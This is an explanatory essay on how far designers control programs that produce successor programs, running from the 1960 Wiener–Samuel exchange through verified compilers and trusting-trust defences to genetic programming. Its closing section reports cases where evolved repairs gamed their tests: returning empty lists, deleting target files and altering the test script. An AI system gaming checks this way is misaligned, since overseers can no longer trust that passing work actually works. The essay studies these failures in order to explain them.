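# Whether designers keep control over programs that generate or modify successor programs

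## Programs that write programs, and what it means to control them

Some computer programs produce other programs. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into instructions for a processor, and a code generator fills in a template with data from a table or a form. Other programs breed thousands of variants and keep the best, or rewrite their own code. Software companies now use language models to write part of the code used to build the next language model. In each case, the person who started the process may never have written or read the code that runs. The question of control over successor programs is how far that person's intentions still govern that code.

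Here, the designer is the person or team who writes the first program and starts the process. A successor is any program that an earlier program produces or alters, including a program's own rewritten version. A generation is one step in which a program produces a successor that can replace it or produce further programs. Programmers write source code, text in a language such as Python or C that a trained person can read. Processors execute machine code, long strings of numbers that stand for elementary operations, which people can read only slowly and with special tools. Other programs translate or alter almost all software before it reaches a processor, so nearly every program in use is a successor of some kind.

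### The exchange in *Science*

In 1960 two men argued about control in the journal *Science*, over a program that played checkers. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular assumption that machines can produce only what people have put into them and so must always remain open to human interference. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The historian Sungook Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the essay as the symbolic start of that decade's new thinking about people and machines.

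The checkers program came from IBM. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move using fixed numerical weights for factors such as pieces gained and how freely the pieces can move, then makes the highest-scoring move. The learning version, as Wiener described it, also stops from time to time to work out from past games which weights would have best matched the won games. It then plays on with the new weights, in effect as a new program. Its programmer chose the list of factors, which did not change. Even so, after ten to twenty hours of play the program was markedly better at checkers than he was. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers, by which he meant only that the control had gaps.

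Wiener allowed that people may, in principle, eventually work out every element of a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they would do so too late. A machine much faster than its maker can finish a task before anybody understands how it did it, and by then criticism is useless. He compared the maker to a patient with ataxia, who has the strength to stand but falls over because his nerves don't signal where his limbs are. An off switch is equally little help to someone who doesn't know when to press it. In one of Wiener's examples, the machine has no intelligence. An owner sets an automatic bottle factory to maximum productivity, and by the time he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him. Wiener's remedy was demanding, since it required human understanding of the machines to grow as fast as their performance.

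Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in September of the same year. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. According to Samuel, the intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". His only exception in that passage was the occasional malfunction.

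Samuel held this view even for machines that make machines. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Gilbert Burck (1964) reported that Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules and the way they modified them, and programs that would instruct one machine to program another, or to design and build a more powerful one. This did not alarm him, because none of it could begin until somebody had shown the machine how to proceed, and to do that people would have to understand more than they did already. I. J. Good (1962), a British statistician, had described a bolder case, in which people educate a machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Samuel's argument covers this case too, since the new design derives from the old machine, which derives from its makers.

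But "derives from" is a weak relation. A bankrupt's debts all derive from contracts that he signed, and he intended none of the bankruptcy.

Samuel's position was much older than 1960. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what to expect of them. His point was that nobody immediately sees everything that follows from a fact they know, so a machine can surprise the person who instructs it. Creative Computing (1977), a magazine for hobbyists, similarly argued that although a computer that learns does so by virtue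 of its program, it is wrong to conclude that the programmer can accurately predict the program's behaviour.

With a short program, Turing could have avoided that kind of surprise by finishing the arithmetic. This was not feasible for Samuel's own checkers program. Burck put the number of possible choices in a game of checkers at 10<sup>40</sup>, and the fastest computer of the day would have needed longer than the supposed age of the universe to go through them. Samuel attributed his program's victories over him to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. Wiener's argument starts from the same premise, so the two men largely agreed about the machine but disagreed about what follows from its speed.

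Each could also find support in the program's record. It played the end game clumsily, and Wiener himself traced this to the decision to use one strategy at every stage of play, a fault that came straight from the programmer, as Samuel would have expected. And human understanding did sometimes catch up: in a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener recalled that the machine had beaten its inventor systematically "until he learned a little more about checkers". (Burck, writing in the same year, had it still beating him.)

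Looking back in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified and attributed them to an "almost paranoid obsession". He had a fair case for the computers of those years. But by his own account, they had been used mainly to store and process information, and twenty years of such use is poor evidence about machines that design more powerful machines.

### Four senses of control

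Separating four meanings of "control" resolves much of the disagreement. Prediction is knowing in advance what the successor will do. Conformity means the successor does what the designer wanted, whether or not anybody knows it. Checking is the designer's ability to tell whether the successor conforms. Correction is the ability to stop or change the successor. A designer can have some of these and lack the others.

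All four turn up in a very small case. A parcel company keeps its prices in a table, with one row for each weight band, and the clerks who look after the table cannot program. A designer therefore writes a code generator that reads the table from top to bottom and writes, for each row, one line of the program that will run at the counter. From a table with three rows it writes this:

```
if the parcel weighs at most 1 kg,  charge £3 and stop
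if the parcel weighs at most 5 kg,  charge £6 and stop
if the parcel weighs at most 20 kg, charge £12 and stop
```

With three rows, the designer can predict the successor perfectly, because she could write it out by hand. If the table grows to forty thousand rows, with destinations and customs classes, she still knows the form of every line, but she can hardly say what a given parcel will cost without running the program. It would be odd to call this a loss, since people often build a machine because they cannot work out its results themselves. If Samuel could have predicted every move of his checkers program, it would have been no stronger than he was. Wiener saw the same tension in slavery, where masters want a slave to be both intelligent and completely subservient, although complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

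A clerk later adds a new band, £9 for parcels up to 10 kg, at the bottom of the table. The unchanged generator then adds a fourth line to the counter program, below the line for 20 kg. The new line is never used, because any parcel up to 10 kg already matches an earlier line. An 8 kg parcel matches the 20 kg line and costs £12.

Here conformity has failed, and Samuel's account of the failure would be correct in every detail. The designer told the generator to write the lines in the order of the rows, and it did. But she wanted each parcel to cost the price of the smallest band that holds it. The table and the rule about order are her specification, which is her intention written down in a form a machine can use. The specification matched her intention only while the clerks happened to type the bands in order of weight.

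Wiener returned to this gap for fifteen years. In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. In the 1960 essay he warned that the purpose people put into a machine had better be the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In the interview with U.S. News & World Report he applied this warning to nuclear war. Nobody has experience of such a war, so a machine could learn to fight one only from war games, and a war game needs a formal criterion for winning. A computer might satisfy that criterion and destroy everything. He wanted machines to show people what would happen if they pushed the button, and when not to push it, but not to make the decision themselves.

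Before releasing each new version, the designer of the parcel program tests it on three parcels of 0.5, 3 and 15 kg, which should cost £3, £6 and £12. The faulty program prices all three correctly, so it passes. It also passes if she adds a rule that a heavier parcel must never cost less than a lighter one. Both tests are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what she wants, and a program can satisfy a proxy without doing what she wants.

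A better check is to compare each price in the table with what the counter program charges for a parcel at exactly that row's limit. At 10 kg the program charges £12 where the row has £9, which reveals the fault. This check catches every discrepancy between program and table, because every parcel fits the same lines as a parcel at the next limit above it. A parcel of 8 kg, for example, fits the same lines as one of 10 kg. If the program charges the right price at all the limits, it also does so at every weight in between, so four comparisons cover an unlimited number of cases.

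Even this check can't catch a mistake in the specification, because it only compares the successor with the specification. If the clerk types £90 in the table where the company meant £9, the program will match the table and the customer will pay £90. Somebody who knows what the company wants has to look at the table.

Correction is easy here, at least at first. The designer changes the generator so that it sorts the rows by weight, runs it again and sends out the result. If she only moves the misplaced line in the counter program by hand, the generator will restore the old order at the next price change. The value of the repair depends on when she makes it. On the first morning, it saves the company a few refunds. After half a year in two thousand branches, it still takes only a few minutes, but the company has already overcharged a great many people.

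Now suppose the counter program is allowed to adjust the table using the day's sales and then run its own copy of the generator. Each branch now has its own line of successor programs, and a repair to the first generator reaches them only if the designer arranged for that beforehand.

Both men can be right about the £12. It came only from a row in the table and a rule that the designer wrote, which is Samuel's point. But nobody foresaw it or wanted it, and with the weaker tests nobody would have noticed it until customers complained. A designer can accept everything Samuel held about the origin of a machine's behaviour and still lack prediction, conformity and checking. His point does help with correction. The fault came from something a person had written, so the designer could trace it back through the generator.

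### Four ways of producing a successor

Whether such a source exists depends on how the successor came about. The four main ways differ in how much of the result the designer writes.

| Way | What the designer writes | What the process supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed translation | A source text or table, and sometimes the rules that translate it | The successor's text, line by line from the source |
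| Variation and selection | A score, a way of making random changes, and some starting material | The successor's text, with no source text behind it |
| Self-rewriting | The first version, and perhaps conditions on which a new version may replace it | Every later version |
| Training a model | The model's layout, the training procedure, a target, and a choice of examples | The weights |

The parcel generator, like a compiler, works by fixed translation. With enough patience, a person can trace any line of the output to the part of the source and the translation rule that produced it.

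Genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, removes that link. The designer's wishes affect the result only through the score. Random changes produced the winning program's text, and the program was kept because it scored well. There may be no other reason for any particular line. Samuel's formula still fits, since the programmer specified the rules, which are to make changes and keep what scores well. But those rules leave almost everything about the winner open, and from the start the score is only a proxy for what the designer wants.

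A self-rewriting program, such as an agent that edits its own code, changes what its designer wrote. Wiener sorted machines into levels, modeled on Bertrand Russell's logical types (classes, classes of classes and so on). A machine on the lowest level follows a fixed policy, and one on the next level improves its policy using the record of past games. He saw no foreseeable limit to how many levels engineers might add, and remarked that each new level requires the study of a much larger past than the one below it. Each level also makes the designer's role less direct. She may have written the rule for changing the rules, but an earlier version of the program wrote the rules now in force. After enough generations, the program may contain nothing she wrote, unless she has made some part of it impossible for the program to change.

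Training produces adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than a text. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and uses its weights to compute how likely each possible next fragment is. By adding one fragment after another, it can write a letter or the source code of another program. A large model has many billions of weights. To set them, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far its output falls short of a target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People choose the examples and the target, but nobody chooses the weights themselves.

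The checkers program was a small, early example of this, with weights that came from a record of games rather than from Samuel himself. But Samuel knew which factor each weight belonged to, so he could tell from the numbers which factors the program now counted more and which less. A single weight in a language model usually doesn't correspond to a known factor. Researchers have slowly found some structure among the weights, but a designer who discovers that her model writes faulty code can't fix the model by moving a misplaced line. She will probably train it further and test it again.

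Samuel saw an exception to his argument but thought it too unlikely to matter. According to Burck, he acknowledged that people might one day build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them. The Perceptron, by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, already imitated the brain in a crude way. It learned to recognise letters and numbers by strengthening the connections behind successful responses. Samuel guessed that the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. If it did happen, he thought, people would be able to control the machine to the extent that they understood it.

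It would be unfair to say that Samuel lost that bet, because language models are not copies of the brain. But they do descend from the same technique of adjusting connections by results, and they undercut the premise his reply to Wiener depended on. Samuel assumed that a programmer must understand how to do something before a machine can do it, so human understanding would always grow as machines became more capable. Training a model takes a target, examples and a great deal of computing, and the designer need not know how the finished model works. Everything in the model still derives from rules that people specified, but knowing this gives the designer very little idea of what the model will write when somebody asks it for a program.

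Working systems often combine these methods. A designer can place a language model inside a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model tools, prompts and a workflow, and let the model propose changes to the scaffold's source code. Another program keeps the versions that do best on a set of tests, and a later version may prepare training examples for the next model. A fault in the outcome can then lie in the scaffold, where a person can read it, in the tests, or somewhere in the model's weights. Every such system also includes fixed translation, because a compiler or similar program must turn whatever a model or random search writes into something a processor can execute.

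## Compilers, macros and code generators

Designers have the most control over the last step, the fixed translation, because they can compare the output with a readable source text. Control then depends only on whether the output does what the source specifies.

### From source text to machine code

Take one line of a parcel program, `price = base + 2 * weight`. A compiler first cuts the text into names, numbers and symbols. From these it builds a tree with the addition at the top and the multiplication below it, so that the processor will multiply before it adds. Then it checks the tree: if `weight` holds a piece of text instead of a number, compilation stops with an error. After that it rewrites the tree in a series of simpler languages, each closer to the processor's own. Partway through, the line looks roughly like this:

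```
t1 = load weight
t2 = t1 * 2
t3 = load base
t4 = t3 + t2
store t4 in price
```

At this stage the compiler can use as many temporary names (t1, t2 and so on) as it needs. A processor has only a few fast storage places, called registers, so a later step assigns a register to each temporary. Here t1 and t2 can share one, because nothing uses t1 after the second line, but t2 and t3 cannot. Optimising steps replace some operations with faster ones that give the same result, such as adding the weight to itself instead of multiplying it by two. Finally, an assembler turns the instructions into numbers, and a linker joins the pieces into one program.

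Each of these steps is safe only under certain conditions, which the compiler's developers have to get right. If they wrongly let two temporaries share a register, one value will silently overwrite another.

### Macros and captured names

A macro is a translation rule that programmers add for themselves. Before the main translation, a macro expander looks through the program for uses of the macro, copies out the macro's body with the user's arguments in place of the parameters, and searches the result again in case it contains further macros. Here is a macro that exchanges the values of two variables, followed by two uses of it:

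```
swap(a, b)          becomes  { new temp = a;      a = b;          b = temp }

swap(price, limit)  becomes  { new temp = price;  price = limit;  limit = temp }
swap(temp, limit)   becomes  { new temp = temp;   temp = limit;   limit = temp }
```

The word `new` creates a variable that exists only between the braces. The first use works. In the second, a programmer who handles chilled parcels has named her own variable `temp`, for temperature. Inside the braces, that name refers to the macro's variable instead. The program copies the limit into the macro's `temp`, copies it back, and discards the macro's `temp` at the closing brace, leaving both of her values unchanged. The macro has captured her variable, and the compiler translates the output because it is a legal program.

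For a long time programmers protected themselves by choosing names that nobody else was likely to use. In 1986 Eugene Kohlbecker and colleagues at Indiana University described a hygienic expander, which keeps track of where each name came from. It gives every variable a macro creates a fresh name at each expansion, so the second use correctly becomes `{ new temp1 = temp; temp = limit; limit = temp1 }`. The opposite accident happens when, for example, a macro calls a function named `round` in a part of the program where the user has a variable of that name. Later hygienic systems let the names in a macro's body keep the meaning they had where its author defined it. Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, added such macros to its standard in the 1990s.

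Hygiene removes this class of faults but not others. Even a hygienic macro that turns `double(x)` into `x + x` runs its argument twice, so if the argument is an instruction to draw the next ticket number, the program draws two tickets.

Staged languages go further by checking the generator's types. In MetaML, which Walid Taha and Tim Sheard designed in the late 1990s, pieces of program are ordinary values with their own types, so code that yields a number has a different type from code that yields text. The following generator writes code that raises a number to a fixed power. Angle brackets enclose code to write out, and a tilde marks where to insert existing code.

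```
power(0, x) = < 1 >
power(n, x) = < ~x * ~power(n - 1, x) >
```

For the third power of a variable `w`, the generator produces `w * (w * (w * 1))`. The type checker examines only the generator's two lines, before the generator runs. If `x` is code that yields a number, the first line gives code that yields a number, and so does the second, provided the call for n - 1 does. So every program the generator produces has the right type. A generator that could multiply a number by the text "kg", or refer to a variable that doesn't exist at that point, fails the check.

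MetaOCaml, typed Template Haskell and the macros of Scala 3 all descend from this idea. The guarantee has a known gap, because a generator can store a piece of code and insert it later, outside the scope of its variables. MetaOCaml catches this when the generator runs. A larger gap is that types describe very little of what a designer wants. If she writes `< 0 >` instead of `< 1 >` in the first line, every generated program still type-checks but computes zero.

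### How often compilers err

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of feeding random programs to C compilers. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generates programs that end by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of the program's variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums, so they didn't need to know the correct one in advance. If the versions from two compilers print the same number and the version from a third prints a different one, the third compiler is probably wrong.

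The hard part was generating random programs that have only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as following a null pointer, after which a program may do anything. It also leaves 52 choices to the compiler. If a program depends on any of these, two compilers can produce different results without either having a bug. Most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines comes from avoiding such programs.

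"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that every compiler tested crashed on valid programs and also produced wrong code without a warning. The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to eleven development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which holds up a release. The version of GCC that shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 to return true. Twenty-three of the bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimisation switched off, a step programmers often take in the hope of avoiding such bugs.

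The team ran a million random programs through successive versions of both compilers to measure how often they produced wrong code. LLVM 2.4 did so for about 7.5% of the programs. The rates for the newest versions tested were 0.0002% for LLVM 2.8 and 0.0054% for GCC 4.5.0. These compilers are now old, and the rates don't carry over to ordinary software because Csmith is designed to produce unusual combinations of features. The newest versions also had an advantage because their developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found. Still, Yang and colleagues warned that programmers who leave the well-tested paths, for example by using automatically generated code, can encounter bugs quite often.

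CompCert, which comes with a mathematical proof of correctness, did much better than the other compilers. In earlier versions, Csmith found six wrong-code errors in a part that the proof didn't cover. It found none in the version then in development, after about six years of processor time. It also found no bugs in CompCert's middle, optimising steps, where all the other compilers had them.

### What CompCert's theorem covers

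CompCert's *Context and motivations* dates the first proof of a compiler's correctness, which covered only arithmetic expressions, to 1967, and a mechanical version to 1972. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at the French institute INRIA went further with CompCert, a proven compiler that people could use for critical software. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines for Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Three quarters of those lines are the proof itself. The compiled programs ran about 12% slower than those from GCC at its second level of optimisation.

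A program's behaviour, for this purpose, is what the outside world can observe: whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by an undefined operation, together with its inputs and outputs. For a source program S and compiled code C, the theorem is:

```
if    the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error,
and   S has behaviour B,
and   B is not a case of going wrong,
then  C has behaviour B
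```

The proof goes through the compiler one translation at a time. For each translation, Leroy defined a relation between the state of the original program and the state of the translated one. He then proved that whenever the original takes a step, the translated program can take matching steps with the same visible effects, after which the relation holds again. If the relation holds at the start, it therefore holds to the end. Since each translation preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain.

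A compiler that stopped with an error on every source program would satisfy the theorem, so usefulness must be tested separately. The theorem also does not cover the compiled code if the source program reads past the end of an array.

The theorem also depends on components it does not cover. Leroy listed the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, the parser, the assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Coq text into a running compiler, and Coq itself. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed these components and the bugs found in them. They found no bugs in the verified parts. Most bugs were in the unverified code at the end of compilation, which expands the last instructions and prints them as text. In one variant of CompCert, this code printed the instruction "and" where the compiler had chosen "nand",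 its negation. Another bug, in copying blocks of memory, silently produced wrong code on four processor families. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé thought it very unlikely that someone would trigger one by accident and prove something false without noticing.

They also describe a more worrying kind of mistake, in which some of the unverified code overwrote registers that the formal definition listed as untouched. Apparently no user got wrong code from this, because CompCert happened not to keep lasting values in those registers. But somebody could have added a common optimisation that relies on them and proved it correct, and the compiler would then have emitted wrong code even though all its proofs still held.

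The unproved part of a verified compiler can be reduced. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&amp;C Platform*, Berard and Kreckel (2026) replaced most of the unproved memory-copying code in a variant of CompCert with a proved step. On 82 processors of a nuclear safety system, this also made the affected functions 1.64 times faster on average.

### Checking each output

Some of CompCert's algorithms have no proof of correctness, including the one it uses to assign registers. The compiler draws a graph that joins any two temporaries whose values the program needs at the same time, then "colours" the graph so that joined temporaries get different registers. The best colouring methods are rules of thumb that are hard to prove correct, so Leroy left this step to unverified code. He then wrote and proved correct a small checker that examines the finished assignment and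 stops the compilation if two joined temporaries share a register.

This is translation validation. A validator takes one source program and one output and returns true or false, and the compiler releases the output only if the answer is true. It is a gate, a check that accepts or rejects a proposed successor before it takes effect. If somebody has proved that the validator returns true only for faithful translations, then the untrusted translator and the validator together are as good as a verified compiler, whatever the translator contains. The arrangement would work even for a generator that nobody understands, as long as there is a source to compare its output with. The price is that some good outputs fail. No program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so a validator has to reject whatever it can't establish. (A further approach has the compiler produce a proof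 along with each output, which the recipient checks. Proofs attached to changes in a running program follow the same idea.)

The nuclear system combines both approaches. Berard and Kreckel work at Framatome, a French company whose TELEPERM XS computers shut reactors down in an emergency. Engineers draw diagrams in which lines carry signals between ready-made blocks, and a generator turns each diagram into C. A separate program then reconstructs the diagram from the C code. It checks that the reconstruction has the same blocks and connections as the engineers' drawing, and that each block that supplies a signal runs before the block that uses it. Blocks with no such link may run in any order, so comparing the C code with one expected listing would reject correct programs. Only code that passes these checks goes on to CompCert.

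Framatome requires that the generator and the checker share no source code, because a fault common to both could hide an error. This separation gives weaker assurance than a proof that the checker is correct, since two teams can make the same mistake independently, but it takes far less work.

### A compiler that compiles itself with a proof

CompCert's proof is about functions written in Coq's own language. To get a program that runs, CompCert's developers have Coq translate those functions into OCaml, then compile the result with the ordinary OCaml compiler, which is unverified.

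Kumar, Myreen and colleagues closed this gap in *CakeML* (2014), for a compiler whose language is close to Standard ML. They wrote the compiler as a function inside the logic of the proof assistant HOL4. A tool translated this function into a CakeML program and proved that the program computes the same function. They then applied the compiler to that program, still inside the logic, which produced a theorem of the form "the compiler, applied to its own source, gives this code". Because the compiler's correctness theorem holds for any source program, including this one, the resulting code correctly implements the compiler. A final translation, also proved correct, turned this code into instructions for an ordinary 64-bit processor.

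Their final theorem covers a machine that has this code in memory and receives some finite input. The machine either finishes with output that the definition of CakeML permits, runs forever where the definition permits that, or stops with a message that memory has run out. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that CompCert, by comparison, assumes that a request for memory always succeeds.

*The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version with twelve intermediate languages and support for five processor families (CakeML's website now lists six). This version outputs machine code, so it avoids the unproved printing step where most of CompCert's bugs turned up. Users still have to trust the formal description of the processor, the definition of the language and HOL4.

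### What passes from one compiler to the next

Developers usually write the compiler for an established language in that language and use the previous version to compile the next. Each new version therefore depends on both its own source code and the machine code of its predecessor.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, pointed out in his 1984 Turing Award lecture that a property absent from all the source code can persist from one compiled generation to the next, so reading the source, however carefully, can't rule it out.

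In the previous section, the parcel designer could trace a fault to something a person had written. With compilers, a fault may trace back to machine code whose source nobody kept. CakeML's theorem addresses this problem directly because it covers the machine code itself. For compilers without such a proof, David Wheeler proposed diverse double-compiling in 2005. This method uses a second compiler, T, with a different origin to check whether the suspect compiler's machine code, A, corresponds to its published source, s.

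1. Compile s with T. The result, A1, should behave as s prescribes, although its bytes differ from those of A, because T chooses different instructions.
2. Compile s with A1. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with A, byte by byte.

If A is a faithful translation of s, then A and A1 are two versions of the same program and must give the same output for the same input. Compiling s with A should give A again, which Wheeler checks beforehand. Compiling s with A1 gives A2, so A2 should be identical to A. If it is, A contains nothing that isn't in s, unless T introduced the same thing.

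The conclusion depends on several assumptions. T must translate this one source correctly and must not carry the same hidden property as A, though it can be slow and have bugs elsewhere. The suspect compiler must be deterministic, so that the same source and settings always give the same bytes. The computer and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy. There is some evidence that T's independence helps against accidental errors, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result on a Csmith program. But they noted that an earlier experiment with independently written programs had found many errors in common, and their finding does not apply to deliberate tampering with both compilers.

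Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler. The files initially differed because of ordinary faults in tcc, which shows that a mismatch needs investigation before anyone calls it sabotage. His 2009 dissertation added a formal proof of the method and tests of three more compilers. GCC matched its source, with an Intel compiler as T. A small Lisp compiler also matched its source, and the comparison exposed a deliberately corrupted version of it.

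Nondeterminism turned out to be a large practical obstacle. Many build tools put the date, a folder name or the accidental order of files into their output, so two untampered builds of the same source differ. The reproducible builds movement, which grew up around the Linux distribution Debian from 2013, removes these differences so that anybody can rebuild a program and get the same bytes. By 2025 more than nine in ten Debian packages passed its tests. A match shows that the distributed program came from the published source, given a particular compiler, but it doesn't rule out a fault the compiler has inherited, because everybody who uses that compiler will get the same faulty bytes.

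Bootstrappable builds address that inheritance by starting from a tiny program. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, announced a chain of package builds that starts from a 357-byte program, short enough for a person to check by hand. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on up to the GCC compiler. The chain still needed a running Linux kernel and a ready-made copy of the interpreter that directs the builds.

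### Faithful to the source

Diverse double-compiling would also pass a compiler whose published source contains the sabotage, because the executable A would match its source s. The stronger methods have the same limit. By Leroy's theorem, compiled code meets any specification that its source program meets, but someone has to show separately that the source does.

Berard and Kreckel accept this for nuclear plants. They write that a proof of faithful translation "does not and will not obsolete" thorough testing of the whole system. With such a proof, they claim, engineers can study the diagram by simulation or formal analysis and rely on the results for the machine code too. A wrong shutdown temperature in the diagram would still reach the machine code, like the £90 that the clerk typed for £9 in the parcel table.

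## Programs bred by variation and selection

In genetic programming, the designer supplies only a scoring rule, called the fitness function, so nobody can compare the resulting program with a source text. John Koza of Stanford University gave the method its standard form in a 1992 book.

### The algorithm

Koza's programs are trees of the kind a compiler builds from a line of source code. The designer chooses which functions may appear inside a tree, which values may stand at the ends of branches, the fitness function, the size of the population and a condition for stopping. The computer then follows these steps:

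1. Build a population of random trees.
2. Run every program on the test cases and compute its fitness.
3. Stop if a program is good enough or the allotted generations have run out.
4. Choose parents at random, with better odds for the fitter programs. One common way is to draw a few programs and take the best of them.
5. Make the next population from the parents. Crossover cuts a branch from each of two parents and exchanges the branches. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. Some parents pass on unchanged.
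6. Go back to step 2.

Since crossover can put any branch anywhere, Koza made every function accept whatever another could produce. Division by zero, for example, returned 1 instead of an error. He typically evolved populations of 500 or more programs for about fifty generations and relied almost entirely on crossover.

Suppose the parcel designer wants a program that charges £3 per kilo. (She could write it herself in a few seconds, which makes it easy to see what goes wrong.) She allows addition and multiplication as functions, with the weight `w` and the numbers 1 and 2 at the ends of branches. Her two test cases are a parcel of 1 kg, which should cost £3, and one of 2 kg, which should cost £6. The fitness function adds up the errors in pounds, so zero is the best score. A population of four might develop like this:

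| Generation | Program | How it arose | Price at 1 kg | Price at 2 kg | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `w + 1` | at random | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | `w * w` | at random | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | `1 + 1` | at random | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | `1 * w` | at random | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | `w * w + 1` | crossover: `w * w` changes places with the `w` in `w + 1` | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | `w` | the other product of that crossover | 1 | 2 | 6 |
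| 1 | `w + w` | mutation of `w + 1` | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | `w * w` | copy | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | `w * w + 2` | mutation of `w * w + 1` | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | `w * w + w` | crossover of `w * w + 1` and `w + w` | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | `1 + w` | the other product of that crossover | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | `w * w + 1` | copy | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The search stops at `w * w + 2`, which has a perfect score but charges £102 for a 10 kg parcel instead of £30. The right program, `w + w + w`, was just as close, since mutation could have produced it by replacing one `w` in `w + w` with a new `w + w`. It also has an error of zero. The fitness function scores both programs equally, so chance decided which one the search found.

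Only two formulas built from these ingredients fit both tests. Any such formula multiplies out to a sum of terms such as 1, w and w × w. At 1 kg every term is worth 1, so a price of £3 means there are three terms. At 2 kg the terms are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and three of them add up to 6 only as 2 + 2 + 2 or 4 + 1 + 1. She wanted the first formula, w + w + w, but got the second, w × w + 1 + 1. A third test at 3 kg would have distinguished them.

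If she also allows subtraction, no number of tests can rule out every wrong program. Adding (w − 1) × (w − 2) × (w − 3) to the right price gives a program that passes at 1, 2 and 3 kg but charges £534 for 10 kg. A longer product does the same for any longer list of tests. She wants the price to rise evenly with weight, but the set-up doesn't include that requirement. Her wish can affect the search only through the functions and values she allows, the fitness function and the test cases, and the search determines whatever these leave open.

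### Repairs that pass the tests

In 2020, Lehman, Clune and colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results, chosen from 90 submissions. They suspect that the most common surprise in the field is that researchers select for something other than what they intended. Because they asked contributors for surprises, the collection can't show how often this happens, but it does provide examples.

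Several of the cases come from GenProg, a program that repairs bugs by genetic programming. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, and GenProg breeds altered versions of the program, scoring each one's fitness by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. Running this version once on a non-empty list would expose the fault.

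In another experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. The researchers inspected the programs by hand and found them still broken. One program had deleted the target files, after which the scoring code gave it and its peers perfect scores. A third group limited how much processor time a program could use, and got programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none. In all these cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

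In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to breed control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier's deck. He expected to need many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the physics simulator. Some of the bred controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store. These values rolled over to zero, so the controllers scored well on a fitness function that rewarded low force.

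Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) give rates rather than anecdotes in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They applied each of the repairs, or patches, that GenProg's developers had reported for a set of 105 defects in real programs, and ran the tests again.

| | Patches | Defects with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as successful | 414 | 55 |
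| Gave correct output on all the tests | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Most of the reported patches therefore failed the tests they were supposed to have passed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the program's exit code, which is 0 if the program reports no error. They never compared the output image with the correct one. For PHP, a programming language, the developers' test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg's testing code ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a patch could alter the test as well as the program being tested. The testing code also discarded the part of the result that records a crash, so a version of PHP that crashed could count as a success.

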